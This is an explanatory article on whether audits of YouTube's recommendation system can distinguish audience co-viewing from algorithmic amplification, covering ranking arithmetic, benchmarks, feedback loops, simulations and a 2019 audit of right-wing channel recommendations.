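# YouTube recommendations and co-viewing: can audits tell audience behaviour from algorithmic amplification?

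## The question and why it is hard to answer

YouTube's recommendation system chooses which videos to suggest to each viewer. Since at least 2016, journalists and academics have audited it by giving it a known input, such as a starting video or a viewing history, and recording what it suggests. Many of these audits concern politics, and several have found that recommendations are uneven between political groups. People disagree about the cause. The system learns largely from what people watch, so its recommendations may simply reflect an imbalance in viewing, or the system may add to the imbalance.

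Suppose an audit collects the suggestions shown beside the videos of two political channels, A and B, and finds that A's videos lead to B far more often than B's lead to A. The same counts could arise in two ways. People who watch A may often go on to watch B, while most of B's audience, which may be much larger, has never heard of A, so the recommendations reflect what viewers already do. Or the system may rank B's videos higher than the habits of A's audience would justify, and so send people to B who would not otherwise have gone there.

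### Recommendations as a network

Audits of YouTube recommendations look at the homepage, the sidebar and "up next". The homepage is what a viewer sees on opening YouTube. According to a company post, it mixes personalised recommendations with subscriptions and the latest news. The sidebar is the list beside a playing video, and "up next" is the first item on that list. (YouTube uses "Up Next" for the whole panel, but researchers tend to use it only for the top item.) A result for the homepage may not hold for the sidebar, because the sidebar depends partly on the video being watched. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of the languages that YouTube promotes in Kyrgyzstan, tested the homepage, search and browsing separately because earlier work had indicated that different sources of recommendations can favour different videos.

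Researchers often store sidebar results as a recommendation graph, a network whose points are videos or channels. An arrow runs from A to B when YouTube recommends B beside A, and each arrow is labelled with how often this happens. Homepage recommendations are hard to represent this way because they don't start from a video.

Two kinds of asymmetry are easy to confuse. A directional asymmetry exists when more recommendations run from group A to group B than from B to A. A partisan asymmetry exists when the recommender treats left-leaning and right-leaning viewers or videos differently. Either can occur without the other. If small channels on the far left and the far right lead to large mainstream channels on their own side, and the large channels rarely lead back, there is a strong directional asymmetry but no partisan one. Conversely, recommendations between every pair of channels could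 be equal in both directions while right-leaning viewers received a much narrower range of suggestions than left-leaning ones.

An audit that counts more recommendation links from left-leaning to right-leaning channels than in the other direction has found a directional asymmetry between two partisan groups. To show a partisan asymmetry as well, it would need further evidence, for instance that right-leaning channels receive more recommendations than left-leaning channels of the same size with similar audiences.

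### How the dispute began

The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022) traces the argument to Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer. A few weeks after the 2016 US presidential election, Chaslot reported that more than 80% of the recommended videos in a sample favoured Donald Trump, whether the first search was for "Trump" or "Clinton". The idea reached a much wider audience in March 2018, when the technology scholar Zeynep Tufekci published "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer" in the New York Times.

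Accounts of Tufekci's claim soon differed. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, described escalation on both sides, from left-wing topics to left-wing conspiracy theories and from conservative topics to conservative ones. Morris also called the underlying test informal and unscientific. Four years later, The Markup summarised Tufekci's article as claiming that YouTube promoted right-wing content. Only The Markup's version alleges a partisan asymmetry, so evidence for one version does not necessarily support the other.

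YouTube argues that its political recommendations mirror audience preferences. Its post cites independent research for the view that what people watch in news and politics reflects preferences visible across their other online habits. But the same post also describes deliberate departures from audience behaviour. Human evaluators rate videos, models extend their ratings to the whole site, and the system then demotes "borderline" videos (those that come close to breaking the rules) and promotes sources it classes as authoritative. YouTube says these judgements can override clicks and watch time. It remains unclear how large these departures are and which political groups, if any, they favour.

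Nearly every account of why this matters cites YouTube's claim that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of the time people spent watching. Neal Mohan, then the company's chief product officer, made the claim on a panel at the CES trade show on 10 January 2018, as reported in CNET's *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch* (2018), which corrected an earlier, mistaken figure the same day. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* gives the figure as about 70% of total views, which is a different quantity because a ten-second view and an hour-long one count equally. *EmoTrack* (2026), a paper on an app for reflecting on one's online behaviour, still gives the figure in the present tense, though it is best read as a company's statement about early 2018.

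The 70% figure also describes how viewers reached videos. A person who clicks a homepage suggestion for a channel they watch every evening adds to it, although they would have found the video anyway. The figure makes it plausible that recommendations could matter a great deal, but a share of watch time cannot show how much viewing they changed.

### Preference, exposure and viewing

Audience behaviour and algorithmic amplification are hard to separate because each affects the other. Viewers' preferences shape what they watch, and the recommender combines data on their viewing with data on the viewing of similar people. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who has never watched a jazz video but is recommended one because other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz. The recommender then shapes exposure, meaning what appears on the viewer's screen. Exposure affects what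 they watch next, because people mostly click on what is in front of them, and that viewing becomes new data for the recommender.

Searches, subscriptions and links from other websites also feed the loop. In the radicalisation argument, viewing also changes preferences, as people come to want what they have been watching.

Viewers' preferences enter this loop twice, by shaping the data the system uses to make predictions and by shaping which suggestions viewers click. This produces confounding, in which a common cause makes two things move together whether or not either affects the other. Suppose researchers find that people whose sidebars contain many right-leaning videos also watch many of them. The sidebar could be influencing what these people watch, but the same pattern would appear even if it had no effect, because a taste for right-leaning videos would fill both the sidebar and the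 watch history.

Watch histories alone cannot separate audience behaviour from algorithmic amplification. Suppose a viewer watched ten videos, six of them right-leaning. Perhaps 60% of the suggestions were right-leaning and the viewer clicked without regard to politics. Or perhaps only 20% were right-leaning and the viewer chose them six times in ten. The watch history would be the same in both cases. According to Brookings, the main difficulty is that a record of consumption combines what the platform supplied with what the user demanded. Recovering the missing lists of suggestions would not be enough, since they would not show what the person would have watched with no suggestions at all.

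Data on recommendations alone have the opposite gap, because they don't show what a person would have watched without the recommendations. Suppose an automated account, given some viewing history, always clicks the up-next video, and 40% of what it ends up watching is highly partisan. A person with the same history who ignored every suggestion, and relied on search and subscriptions, might have reached 60%. In that case the recommender had a moderating effect. If the person would have reached only 10%, the recommender pushed hard towards partisan videos. The audit would find 40% in both cases. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) argue that audits in general have this problem, because the recommender is responsible only for the difference between the two viewers and an audit observes only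 one of them.

This objection differs from the more familiar one that automated accounts are unrealistic. Brookings points out that a scripted visit to YouTube carries no real user's history, so the system lacks the data it normally works with. Researchers can largely fix that by copying real histories into their accounts or by recruiting real users. But the comparison is still missing, because even a perfectly lifelike account that clicks by a fixed rule doesn't show what the person it copies would have chosen.

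### Four benchmarks

Calling something amplified means comparing it with a baseline. In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) ask "amplified relative to what?" and find no impartial answer. Twitter at least had a convenient baseline, because it kept 1% of users on a chronological feed when it introduced an algorithmic timeline in 2016. Researchers later compared how far politicians' tweets travelled in the two groups. YouTube has no such easy baseline, because a chronological list of every new upload would be useless.

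EU DisinfoLab's *Mapping algorithmic amplification* (2025) still found no common definition of amplification, and attributed this to platforms' unwillingness to define or disclose their mechanisms. More disclosure would help with the counting, but somebody would still have to choose a baseline to compare the counts with.

Work on YouTube draws on four benchmarks, often without naming them:

- *Supply* is a group's share of the videos available on the site.
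- *Views* is its share of all viewing.
- *Co-viewing* is how often the same people watch two videos or channels, usually within one session or a fixed period.
- *Unaided choice* is what a person would pick with no recommender.

Recommendations mirror a benchmark when they match it and amplify when they exceed it. Suppose 40 of every 100 recommendations beside channel A's videos lead to channel B. The percentages below are invented, but they could all be true at once.

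| Benchmark | B's share by that benchmark | Recommendations divided by benchmark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply: share of political videos on the site | 10% | 4.0 | amplification |
| Views: share of all political viewing | 40% | 1.0 | mirroring |
| Co-viewing: share of the other videos A's viewers watch in the same session | 50% | 0.8 | below the benchmark |
| Unaided choice: share A's viewers would pick without a recommender | 25% | 1.6 | amplification |

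A critic could truthfully report that YouTube recommends B four times as often as B's output warrants, and the company could truthfully reply that it recommends B less often than A's viewers watch B.

Flat-earth videos are a real example. YouTube reports that people upload far more videos claiming that the Earth is flat than videos claiming that it is round, but that the flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average. Their share of views is therefore smaller than their share of uploads, so a recommender that matched supply would amplify them relative to views. One of the better-known audit results is also hard to interpret without knowing the supply. The study described by Brookings found that recommendations drifted moderately to the right for users of every ideology. Its team could not tell from their data whether the algorithm favoured conservative videos in a balanced library, or the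 library itself leaned conservative and the algorithm sampled it fairly.

Unaided choice comes closest to what most people mean when they ask whether YouTube pushes anyone anywhere. It is also the one benchmark that nobody can simply count. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, give it an exact form inside a simulation. Each video has a utility for each user, a number expressing how much that user values it. For user *i* and topic *q*, the benchmark is

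relative utility of *q* for *i* = (sum of *i*'s utilities for the videos in *q*) ÷ (sum of *i*'s utilities for all videos).

A recommender amplifies a topic for a user when the topic makes up a larger share of what they watch than it would if they drew videos at random from the whole catalogue, with each video's chance proportional to its utility to them. If the random draw would give a share of 25% and the user watches 50%, the recommender has amplified the topic for that user. Researchers set the utilities in a simulation, but with real people they have to estimate them or find some substitute for a world without recommendations.

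Co-viewing is far easier to measure than unaided choice, but it can be a poor substitute. In the table, A's viewers watch B in 50% of cases but would choose it unaided in only 25%. Such a gap can arise because the counted sessions already include clicks on earlier recommendations. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* demonstrates the general problem with a small simulation of a social network of 100 accounts, whose interests all come from the same distribution. The ranking shows each account the posts nearest to its own interests, but gives a few accounts an arbitrary boost. Each time one account sees another, it has a 5% chance of following it.

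After 50 rounds, the researchers measured amplification in the usual way, dividing the number of times the favoured accounts appeared under the ranking by the number of times they appeared in a chronological feed of followed accounts. When the current boost was small, the ratio was below one, as if the system were holding the favoured accounts back. Even a very large boost raised it barely above one. Earlier favouritism had filled everyone's follow lists with these accounts, so it also affected the chronological feed, which was meant to be a neutral baseline, and the division cancelled it out.

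That simulation concerns follow lists, so it applies to YouTube only by analogy. A follow lasts until someone cancels it, whereas viewing records change as people watch new things, so old favouritism might fade from them faster. Still, co-viewing records come from people who were using the recommender at the time. If recommendations closely match those records, the system may simply be reflecting viewers' habits, or years of its recommendations may have shaped those habits.

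## How co-viewing data can produce lopsided recommendations

Google engineers have published papers on YouTube's recommender since 2010, and co-viewing plays some part in every version they describe. The recommender has to turn viewing data into a short ranked list, and depending on how it does this, the same audience's viewing can produce recommendations that favour large channels or small ones. If 5% of channel A's viewers also watch channel B, the share of recommendations beside A's videos that lead to B may therefore be higher or lower than 5%.

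### The 2010 relatedness score

Davidson, Liebald and colleagues (2010), in *The YouTube video recommendation system*, describe a system that counted, usually over a period of 24 hours, how often people watched two videos in the same session. For a seed video *i*, from which the recommendations start, and a candidate video *j*, the relatedness score is

r(*i*, *j*) = c(*i*, *j*) ÷ f(*i*, *j*)

The top term, c(*i*, *j*), is the co-visitation count: the number of times people watched both videos within a session. The bottom term, f(*i*, *j*), is a normalisation, which adjusts for the popularity of the two videos. Without it, a hit video would look related to almost everything, because part of every audience has seen it. One of the simplest normalisations is

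f(*i*, *j*) = c(*i*) × c(*j*)

where c(*i*) and c(*j*) are the total counts for each video across all sessions.

All candidates for one seed share the same c(*i*), so their order depends only on c(*i*, *j*) ÷ c(*j*), the fraction of the candidate's viewing that overlaps with the seed's. Davidson and colleagues point out that this favours less popular videos. They offer the formula as an example and allow for other normalisations, so it may not be exactly what YouTube ran.

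The system then kept the highest-scoring candidates above a minimum score and drew an arrow from the seed to each of them, forming YouTube's own recommendation graph. Although the score between two videos is the same in both directions, an arrow can run from A to B without one running back, because B can be among the best candidates for A while A ranks far lower for B.

To personalise suggestions, the system started from videos the user had watched or liked and followed the arrows for a few steps. After two steps, it could reach a video that had no viewers in common with the one it started from.

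### Opposite arrows from the same audience

An invented example shows how much the normalisation matters. For simplicity it uses channels and viewers instead of videos and sessions.

Suppose mainstream channel M has 100,000 viewers, fringe channel F has 1,000, and 500 people watch both. Then 50% of F's viewers watch M, but only 0.5% of M's viewers watch F. This 100-fold difference comes from the sizes of the two audiences, before any recommender is involved.

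The example also includes a second mainstream channel, N, with 80,000 viewers, and a second fringe channel, G, with 2,000. The table shows their overlaps with M and F.

| Seed | Candidate | Shared viewers | Candidate's audience | Shared viewers ÷ candidate's audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | N | 20,000 | 80,000 | 0.25 |
| M | F | 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| M | G | 400 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| F | M | 500 | 100,000 | 0.005 |
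| F | N | 300 | 80,000 | 0.00375 |
| F | G | 200 | 2,000 | 0.1 |

Suppose each channel's page has room for one recommendation, and viewers behave the same way whichever ranking method the system uses. If the system ranks by the number of shared viewers, M's page recommends N and F's page recommends M, so an auditor would see fringe viewers being steered back to the mainstream. If it divides that number by the size of the candidate channel's audience, M's page recommends F and F's page recommends G, so the auditor would see a path from the mainstream into the fringe and then deeper into it.

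Both rankings are valid. A viewer of M is 40 times as likely to watch N as to watch F, which is a good reason to recommend N. But F has the more distinctive connection to M. If the site has a million users, M reaches 10% of them, so 10% of any channel's viewers would watch M by chance. The actual figure is 25% for N and 50% for F. Counting shared viewers shows what M's viewers usually watch, while dividing that count by each channel's audience size shows which channels have a special affinity to M.

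But dividing makes scores based on very small counts too noisy to rank channels by. A channel with two viewers who both happen to watch M scores a perfect 1.0 and outranks everything in the table. *Content-based Related Video Recommendations*, a Google demonstration of suggestions based on what videos contain, explains that co-viewing methods work well only when both videos are fairly popular, because many people have to watch them in sequence. A system could require a minimum number of shared viewers, but then the smallest channels would disappear from the recommendations, however loyal their audiences were.

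### The effect of a short list

A ranked list also has a limited length. Roth, Mazières and Menezes (2020), in *Tubes & Bubbles*, sent YouTube thousands of anonymous requests and got at most 20 suggestions per request. Repeated requests for one video kept returning a core of about 24 suggestions, so the videos on the list changed slowly.

Suppose that 30 large channels each share 5,000 viewers with M, and 200 small channels each share 500. The small channels account for 100,000 of the 250,000 overlaps, or 40%, so a list of 20 recommendations proportional to co-viewing would include eight of them. If the system ranks channels by the number of shared viewers, the list includes no small channels, because all 30 large ones rank higher. Now suppose the system divides shared viewers by each channel's total audience, which is 50,000 for each large channel and 1,000 for each small one. The small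 channels then score 0.5 and the large ones 0.1, so small channels take all 20 places.

The cut-off can also create a partisan asymmetry. If 20 right-leaning channels each share 1,000 viewers with M and 100 left-leaning channels each share 200, both sides have 20,000 overlaps in total, but the top 20 channels by shared viewers are all right-leaning. The system needs no information about politics for this to happen, because the asymmetry arises when one side's audience is concentrated in a few channels and the other's is spread across many.

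So recommendations based entirely on audience behaviour can still differ from it. In both examples, the list differs from the co-viewing benchmark without any editorial preference for either group. When an audit finds such a difference, that is evidence that the system does more than reproduce audience behaviour, but the difference may come from the arithmetic of ranking.

### From counts to predictions

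By 2016 YouTube had replaced the simple graph with neural networks, models that learn their internal numbers from examples. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes two of them. The first picks a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, and the second ranks them.

The first network represents every video *j* by an embedding, a list of numbers v(*j*), and represents the user in their current situation by another list, u. It then estimates the probability that the user's next watch is video *i*:

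P(next watch is *i*) = exp(v(*i*) · u) ÷ sum over all videos *j* of exp(v(*j*) · u)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, which gives a large value when the lists are similar. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. In the paper's experiments, each embedding had 256 numbers, and the network calculated u from up to 50 recent watches and 50 recent searches, along with details such as location and age.

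As a result, the "people also watched" graph no longer has one fixed set of arrows, because the suggestions depend on the viewer's history. Two videos can also end up close together even if nobody has watched both, because their audiences watch other videos in common. An auditor who counts shared viewers for that pair will find none, even though the recommendation still comes from what people watch.

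The network also learns from the order in which people watch videos. Covington and colleagues report "very asymmetric co-watch probabilities". People watch a series from the first episode onwards, and they often start a musical genre with its most popular artists before moving on to niche ones. The 2010 count ignored order. The 2016 team got much better results by training the network to predict the next watch from earlier ones than by training it to predict a video removed from a random point in the history. If people tend to move from mainstream politics to niche politics, a network trained this way should recommend in that direction too, and the asymmetry in its recommendations would reflect how people actually watch.

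Yet YouTube didn't want to predict the next watch perfectly. In the paper's example, a user who has just searched for Taylor Swift is most likely to watch a video from the search results next. But repeating those results on the homepage worked very badly, so the engineers withheld the order of searches from the network. They also corrected for the network's bias towards older videos, and took the same number of training examples from each user so that very active viewers wouldn't dominate the training data.

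That last choice affects what an auditor should compare the recommendations with. Suppose ten people watch 100 political videos a day each and 990 people watch one. The ten are 1% of the viewers but account for just over half of the views. A benchmark based on total views would give their tastes far more weight than the network's training does, so the recommendations could differ from that benchmark even if they closely matched the typical viewer's habits.

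By 2019 co-viewing was one of several sources of candidate videos for YouTube's recommendations. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes one method that matches the topic of the current video, another that uses how often people watched two videos together, and a third that uses the user's history. The system pools the candidates and predicts, among other things, whether the user will click on each video, how long they will watch it, and whether they will like or dismiss it. A formula combines these predictions into one score, using weights that engineers set by hand to balance engagement against satisfaction. Changing the weights can change which channels rank highest even if the audience stays the same.

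Earlier models identified each video by a random label, so they had no information about a new upload until people watched it. *Better Generalization with Semantic IDs* (2023) tested replacing these labels with semantic IDs in the model that ranks YouTube's next-video suggestions. A semantic ID is a sequence of codes (eight in that experiment) calculated from the video's content. Similar videos have similar IDs, so what the model learns about one video can carry over to others like it. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial on the method, reports that Google, Kuaishou and Meta have used such IDs in ranking, and that the IDs improve results for items with little viewing data.

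He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, went further by building co-viewing into the IDs themselves. During training, their method makes the IDs of videos more similar if the videos often appear in the same viewing sequences, and less similar if they don't. They then further trained a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, on an equal mix of viewing histories and video descriptions. Finally, they trained the model to produce the ID of the next video a user clicked, with a hand-designed reward that gave some clicks more influence than others. PLUM was already in production when the paper appeared, and it selects both long videos and Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos.

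In such a system, co-viewing helps determine how each video is represented, and the system is again trained to predict viewing behaviour. It may recommend a fringe video with almost no viewers beside M because the video resembles others that M's audience watches. The fringe video would look heavily amplified when compared with its own co-viewing record, but it might not when compared with the record of similar videos. Comparing recommendations with pairwise viewing counts made sense for the 2010 system, but it is a much rougher test of the current one.

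There is some direct evidence that a recommender's design matters even when the data stay fixed. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) ran several recommenders on the same users and compared their suggestions with each user's history, counting items that carried warnings for content such as gore. On a film dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone amplified such content most, while a personalised method recommended less of it than users' histories contained. On a second dataset, random recommendations amplified it most and a personalised method least. The study did not involve YouTube or politics, but it shows that the same histories can lead to amplification under one method and reduction under another.

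### When recommendations enter the viewing record

On YouTube, viewing data depend on the recommendations, unlike the data considered so far. The company says recommendations drive more viewing than either subscriptions or search.

Suppose that 5 in every 100 viewers of A would go on to watch B without a recommendation. YouTube recommends B, and 10% of the other 95 click. That adds 9.5 viewers, so the observed overlap is 14.5%, 2.9 times what it would have been without the recommendation. If 14.5% of the recommendations beside A's videos then lead to B, they match co-viewing exactly, and the recommender appears only to reflect audience behaviour.

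YouTube's click logs can't recover the 5%, because some of the original five may also have reached B by clicking the recommendation.

What happens over time depends on how strongly viewers respond. Suppose a new group of viewers with the same tastes arrives in each period, and the system promotes B in proportion to the overlap *o* it saw in the previous one. A fraction *k* × *o* of those who wouldn't have gone to B unaided now click. The next overlap is

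next *o* = 0.05 + 0.95 × *k* × *o*

If *k* is 0.5, the overlap rises from 5% to 7.4%, then to 8.5%, and levels off at about 9.5%. If *k* is 2, it rises from 5% to 14.5%, then 32.6%, then 66.8%, and in the following period everyone watches B. In both cases the system only promotes B in proportion to recent co-viewing. A feedback loop can therefore level off at a modest overlap or keep growing until everyone watches B, and we can't predict which will happen just from knowing that recommendations follow co-viewing.

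The loop can also reduce viewing of B. If the recommendations beside A's videos draw away two of the five people who would have gone to B, the recorded overlap falls to 3%. A system trained on that record would underestimate the audience's interest in B.

Zhao and colleagues at Google note that a person may click a video because it was ranked high, not because they liked it best, so a model trained on those clicks learns to favour what the previous system favoured. To correct for position bias, the tendency to click whatever is near the top, they add a small network that learns how much a video's position and the viewer's device affect the chance of a click. The main network learns how useful the video is to the viewer. The system leaves position out when making live recommendations.

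In a live test on YouTube, the correction raised engagement by 0.24%. One alternative raised it by 0.01%, and another lowered it by 0.07%. A gain in engagement suggests that the model's predictions improved, but it doesn't measure how much of the loop remains. The method can discount a click that B received for being first on the list. It can do much less if B never appeared on the list, because there are no clicks to correct. The paper says that other biases in the data may be unknown and that how to reduce them is an open question.

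The 2016 system had a different partial safeguard. It learned from all viewing of YouTube videos, including those embedded in other websites, and not just from clicks on recommendations. The engineers wanted new videos to have a chance of surfacing and discoveries made elsewhere to spread. This brings in some viewing that the recommender didn't cause. But a viewer who searches for a channel today may have first found it through a recommendation last year, so even this viewing is not completely independent of the recommender.

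### What happens in simulations

Researchers set viewers' preferences themselves in a simulation, so they can study the feedback loop knowing what each viewer prefers. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) used "algorithmic confounding" to mean training or testing a recommender on data that earlier recommendations had affected. In their simulations, this made users' behaviour more alike without making the items they consumed more valuable to them.

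If the same thing happens on YouTube, it inflates the overlap between audiences, and therefore the co-viewing benchmark. But the size of the effect in a simulation depends on how the researchers assume people choose, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is on YouTube.

A later study, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), simulated users who take some fixed share of their choices from a recommender. At the end of the simulation, users who relied on it more could appear to have more varied consumption than those who relied on it less. But although heavier reliance changed where people started, each person's consumption narrowed over time under every recommender tested, whatever the share. Variety across the whole population fell as well. An audit that takes one snapshot could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that follows the same system for months.

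Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran the simulation most directly relevant to the YouTube debate. They tested whether one simple recommender could produce two sets of findings that seem to conflict. Bots that blindly follow recommendations tend to reach more extreme videos, while records of real viewers suggest that recommendations are not the main route to such videos.

The model has 600 users, placed on a political scale from left to right, and 600 items in five topics: 75 Far Left, 125 Left, 200 Centre, 125 Right and 75 Far Right. Users value items near their own position, and the extreme topics appeal strongly to a few users and very little to everyone else. The recommender has no information about politics. To score an item for a user, it finds the ten other users whose consumption records are most similar to that user's and calculates the share of them who have consumed the item, giving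 more weight to the most similar users. It shows the user 20 items at a time.

The researchers first let users choose according to their preferences, for an average of 60 rounds each, to build a record of consumption. Then they wiped one user's record, gave that user a single starting item and observed what followed. They did this for many users under two rules for clicking.

Under the first rule, users clicked at random, as a simple bot would. Wherever they started, the recommender showed them more and more of the two extreme topics. For those who started with one Far Right item, the Far Right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. Far Right items make up 12.5% of the catalogue, so the drift is real but moderate.

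Under the second rule, users started with an item from their favourite topic and chose items according to how much they valued them. Those who started in the Centre were rarely shown extreme items and rarely chose them. Those who started on the Far Right got roughly as much Far Right material as the random clickers did. No group consumed a larger share of extreme items than the relative utility benchmark, which is the share that preference alone would produce, so by that standard the recommender reduced the consumption of extreme content.

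A bot that clicks at random and a centrist who chooses by preference probably get different recommendations because their clicks change their records in different ways. The bot sometimes picks a Far Right item, which makes its record more like those of Far Right fans. The recommender then finds more of those fans among the bot's ten nearest users and suggests other things they like. The centrist nearly always passes over such items, so their record stays similar to those of other centrists. After a few rounds, the bot and the centrist no longer have the same nearest users, even though they use the same recommender.

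The researchers say the same pattern could appear with any niche subject, such as Japanese carpentry, whether or not the content is extreme. Whether the explanation fits political videos therefore depends on how niche they are. It is plausible that extreme videos on YouTube are niche enough, and an earlier study by some of the same researchers supports this. It is much less plausible for large partisan channels with millions of viewers, which many audits also cover.

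Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their result to an existence proof, because it shows that a simple system can produce both findings but they tested only one set of parameters. The result undermines the common inference that real viewers drift towards extreme videos if a bot does, but it doesn't show that YouTube holds extreme content back. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, a review of 144 articles, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) say that simulations are easy to repeat and let researchers vary one factor at a time, but rest on heavy assumptions and are poor at revealing effects that nobody thought to include.

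The model assumes that users' preferences never change, so it can't be used to test the claim that watching partisan videos gives people a taste for more of them. If preferences did change with viewing, an occasional click on an extreme item could make the next one more attractive, and people might come to behave more like the bot. The model also assumes that left and right have equal numbers of items and equally devoted audiences, so it can't produce a partisan asymmetry. Giving one side a smaller catalogue or a more concentrated audience would probably produce one, but its size and direction would depend on data from YouTube's actual viewers.

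## Recommendation networks collected without a watch history

The simplest way to audit YouTube's recommendations is to collect them as an anonymous visitor. A program opens a video or channel page without logging in, copies the suggestions, clears its cookies and moves on to the next page. Researchers call this a cold-start audit, because the visitor has no watch history. They label the channels by politics, combine the lists into a recommendation graph and add up the recommendations between groups. Some also simulate walks, in which a viewer starts at one channel and follows a few random recommendations in a row.

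This method is cheap and needs no volunteers. Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx observe in *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms* (2025) that research on "rabbit holes" (paths of recommendations into ever narrower or more extreme material) has tended to rely on it. The method also seems to avoid confounding. If no visitor has a watch history, differences between the lists can't come from differences between visitors, so any imbalance appears to come from the recommendation system.

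### An audit of three right-wing groups

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, tested the claim that viewers move from milder right-wing channels to extreme ones. (Horta Ribeiro later led the simulation study described above.) They sorted 281 channels into three groups:

- The *Intellectual Dark Web*, or IDW (85 channels), is a loose set of academics and podcast hosts, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan. They discuss controversial subjects like race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views.
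- The *alt-lite* (112 channels) consists of right-wing activists who deny being white supremacists but often flirt with white supremacist ideas.
- The *alt-right* (84 channels) is a loose part of the white supremacist movement, with fringe aims such as a white ethnostate.

Another 68 channels belonging to large media outlets served as a comparison, which brought the total to 349.

Two of the researchers labelled most of the channels by hand and agreed about 76% of the time before discussing the rest. When a channel was hard to place, they chose the milder group over the alt-right, and the alt-lite over the IDW. In a reply to critics, *Comments on "Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube"*, Horta Ribeiro (2019) admitted a few mistakes, the significant one being between the IDW and the alt-lite. The team also found some of the channels through YouTube's lists of related channels, which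 probably makes the groups look more tightly linked than a random sample of channels with the same politics would.

Between May and July 2019, the team repeatedly collected video recommendations, which appeared beside a video, and channel recommendations, which appeared on a channel's own page. They collected 2,474,044 video recommendations and 14,283 channel recommendations. The results that drew most attention come from the channel recommendations.

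| From | To | Share of channel recommendations | Share of video recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDW | alt-lite | 22.9% | 1.57% |
| alt-lite | IDW | 13.7% | 2.46% |
| alt-lite | alt-right | 3.4% | 0.13% |
| alt-right | alt-lite | 42.9% | 1.15% |
| media | alt-lite | 4.4% | 0.08% |
| alt-lite | media | 2.8% | 3.24% |

(For channel recommendations from the alt-lite to the alt-right, the paper's text gives 3.08% and its table 3.38%. Only the table's figure makes the row add up to 100%.)

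Each percentage in the first two rows is a share of the source group's own recommendations, so it doesn't account for the alt-lite having more channels than the IDW. 23% of IDW recommendations lead to the alt-lite and only 14% of alt-lite recommendations lead back, which looks like the start of a path to the right. If every channel counts equally, though, the 85 IDW channels send the alt-lite the equivalent of 19 channels' full lists, and the 112 alt-lite channels send back the equivalent of 15. The imbalance is then about 1.3 to 1 instead of 1.7 to 1, and in the video recommendations it runs the other way.

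The alt-lite was the only other group whose channel recommendations led to the alt-right. About 3% of its channel recommendations did so, while 43% of the alt-right's led to the less extreme alt-lite. For the large media outlets, the direction depends on the type of recommendation. Channel recommendations led more from the media to the alt-lite than back, while video recommendations led far more from the alt-lite to the media.

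The team then simulated 10,000 five-step walks from each type of starting point, choosing the first channel in proportion to its subscribers. On the channel graph, about 4% of walks from the alt-lite and 1.5% of walks from the IDW reached an alt-right channel. About 25% of walks from the IDW reached the alt-lite, but only about 10% did so on the first step, less than half the 23% the table would suggest. The table counts every channel equally, so the biggest IDW channels probably led to the alt-lite less often than the small ones.

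On the video graph, only about 0.05% of walks from the alt-lite reached the alt-right. Even this is a high estimate, because the researchers kept the walker inside the study, although about four in five video recommendations led to channels outside it. A walker free to leave would have stayed inside for all five steps only about three times in 10,000. The researchers gave more weight to the channel walks, which could end when they left the labelled channels. This makes the channel walks more realistic, but viewers saw channel recommendations only if they opened a channel's page, whereas video recommendations appeared beside whatever they were watching.

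BuzzFeed News' *How YouTube’s Channel Recommendations Push Users To The Fringe* describes networks of suggested channels that were much larger among mainstream, conservative and far-right channels than on the left and far left. This could reflect a partisan asymmetry in the recommendations, or there could simply have been more right-wing channels to recommend. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' study can't settle which, because it has no comparable groups on the left.

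### Commenters as a stand-in for co-viewing

To find out whether these recommendations mirror audience behaviour, an auditor needs to know who watches what. YouTube doesn't publish that, but comments show user names. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than 72 million comments by about six million users, which allows a rough test of co-viewing. One of their measures is the overlap coefficient. For two sets of commenters, A and B, it is

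overlap(A, B) = number of people in both ÷ number of people in the smaller set

In 2018 the overlap coefficient between alt-right commenters and each of the other two groups, the alt-lite and the Intellectual Dark Web (IDW), was about 50%. The coefficient divides the number of shared commenters by the size of the smaller group, here the alt-right, so about half of alt-right commenters also commented on alt-lite channels, and about half on IDW channels. The share of alt-lite commenters who commented on alt-right channels was smaller, because the alt-lite had more commenters. The coefficient is also the same in both directions, so it can't be compared with recommendations that run more one way than the other.

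In the paper's appendix, the researchers identified people who had commented on only one group of channels in 2017 and who commented again on any of the 349 channels in 2018. They then counted how many of these people had reached another group.

| From | To | Share of channel recommendations | Share of 2017 commenters who reached the group in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| alt-lite | alt-right | 3.4% | 12.5% |
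| IDW | alt-right | 0% | 6.9% |
| media | alt-right | 0% | 3.6% |
| alt-right | alt-lite | 42.9% | 44.8% |
| alt-right | media | 1.4% | 54.3% |

The main direction of movement between groups can reverse depending on whether the same commenters are counted in absolute numbers or as a share of each group. In absolute numbers, 44,017 people went from the alt-lite to the alt-right and 13,435 went the other way, which could suggest a pipeline towards the extreme. As a share of each group, alt-right commenters were 3.6 times as likely to reach the alt-lite as alt-lite commenters were to reach the alt-right.

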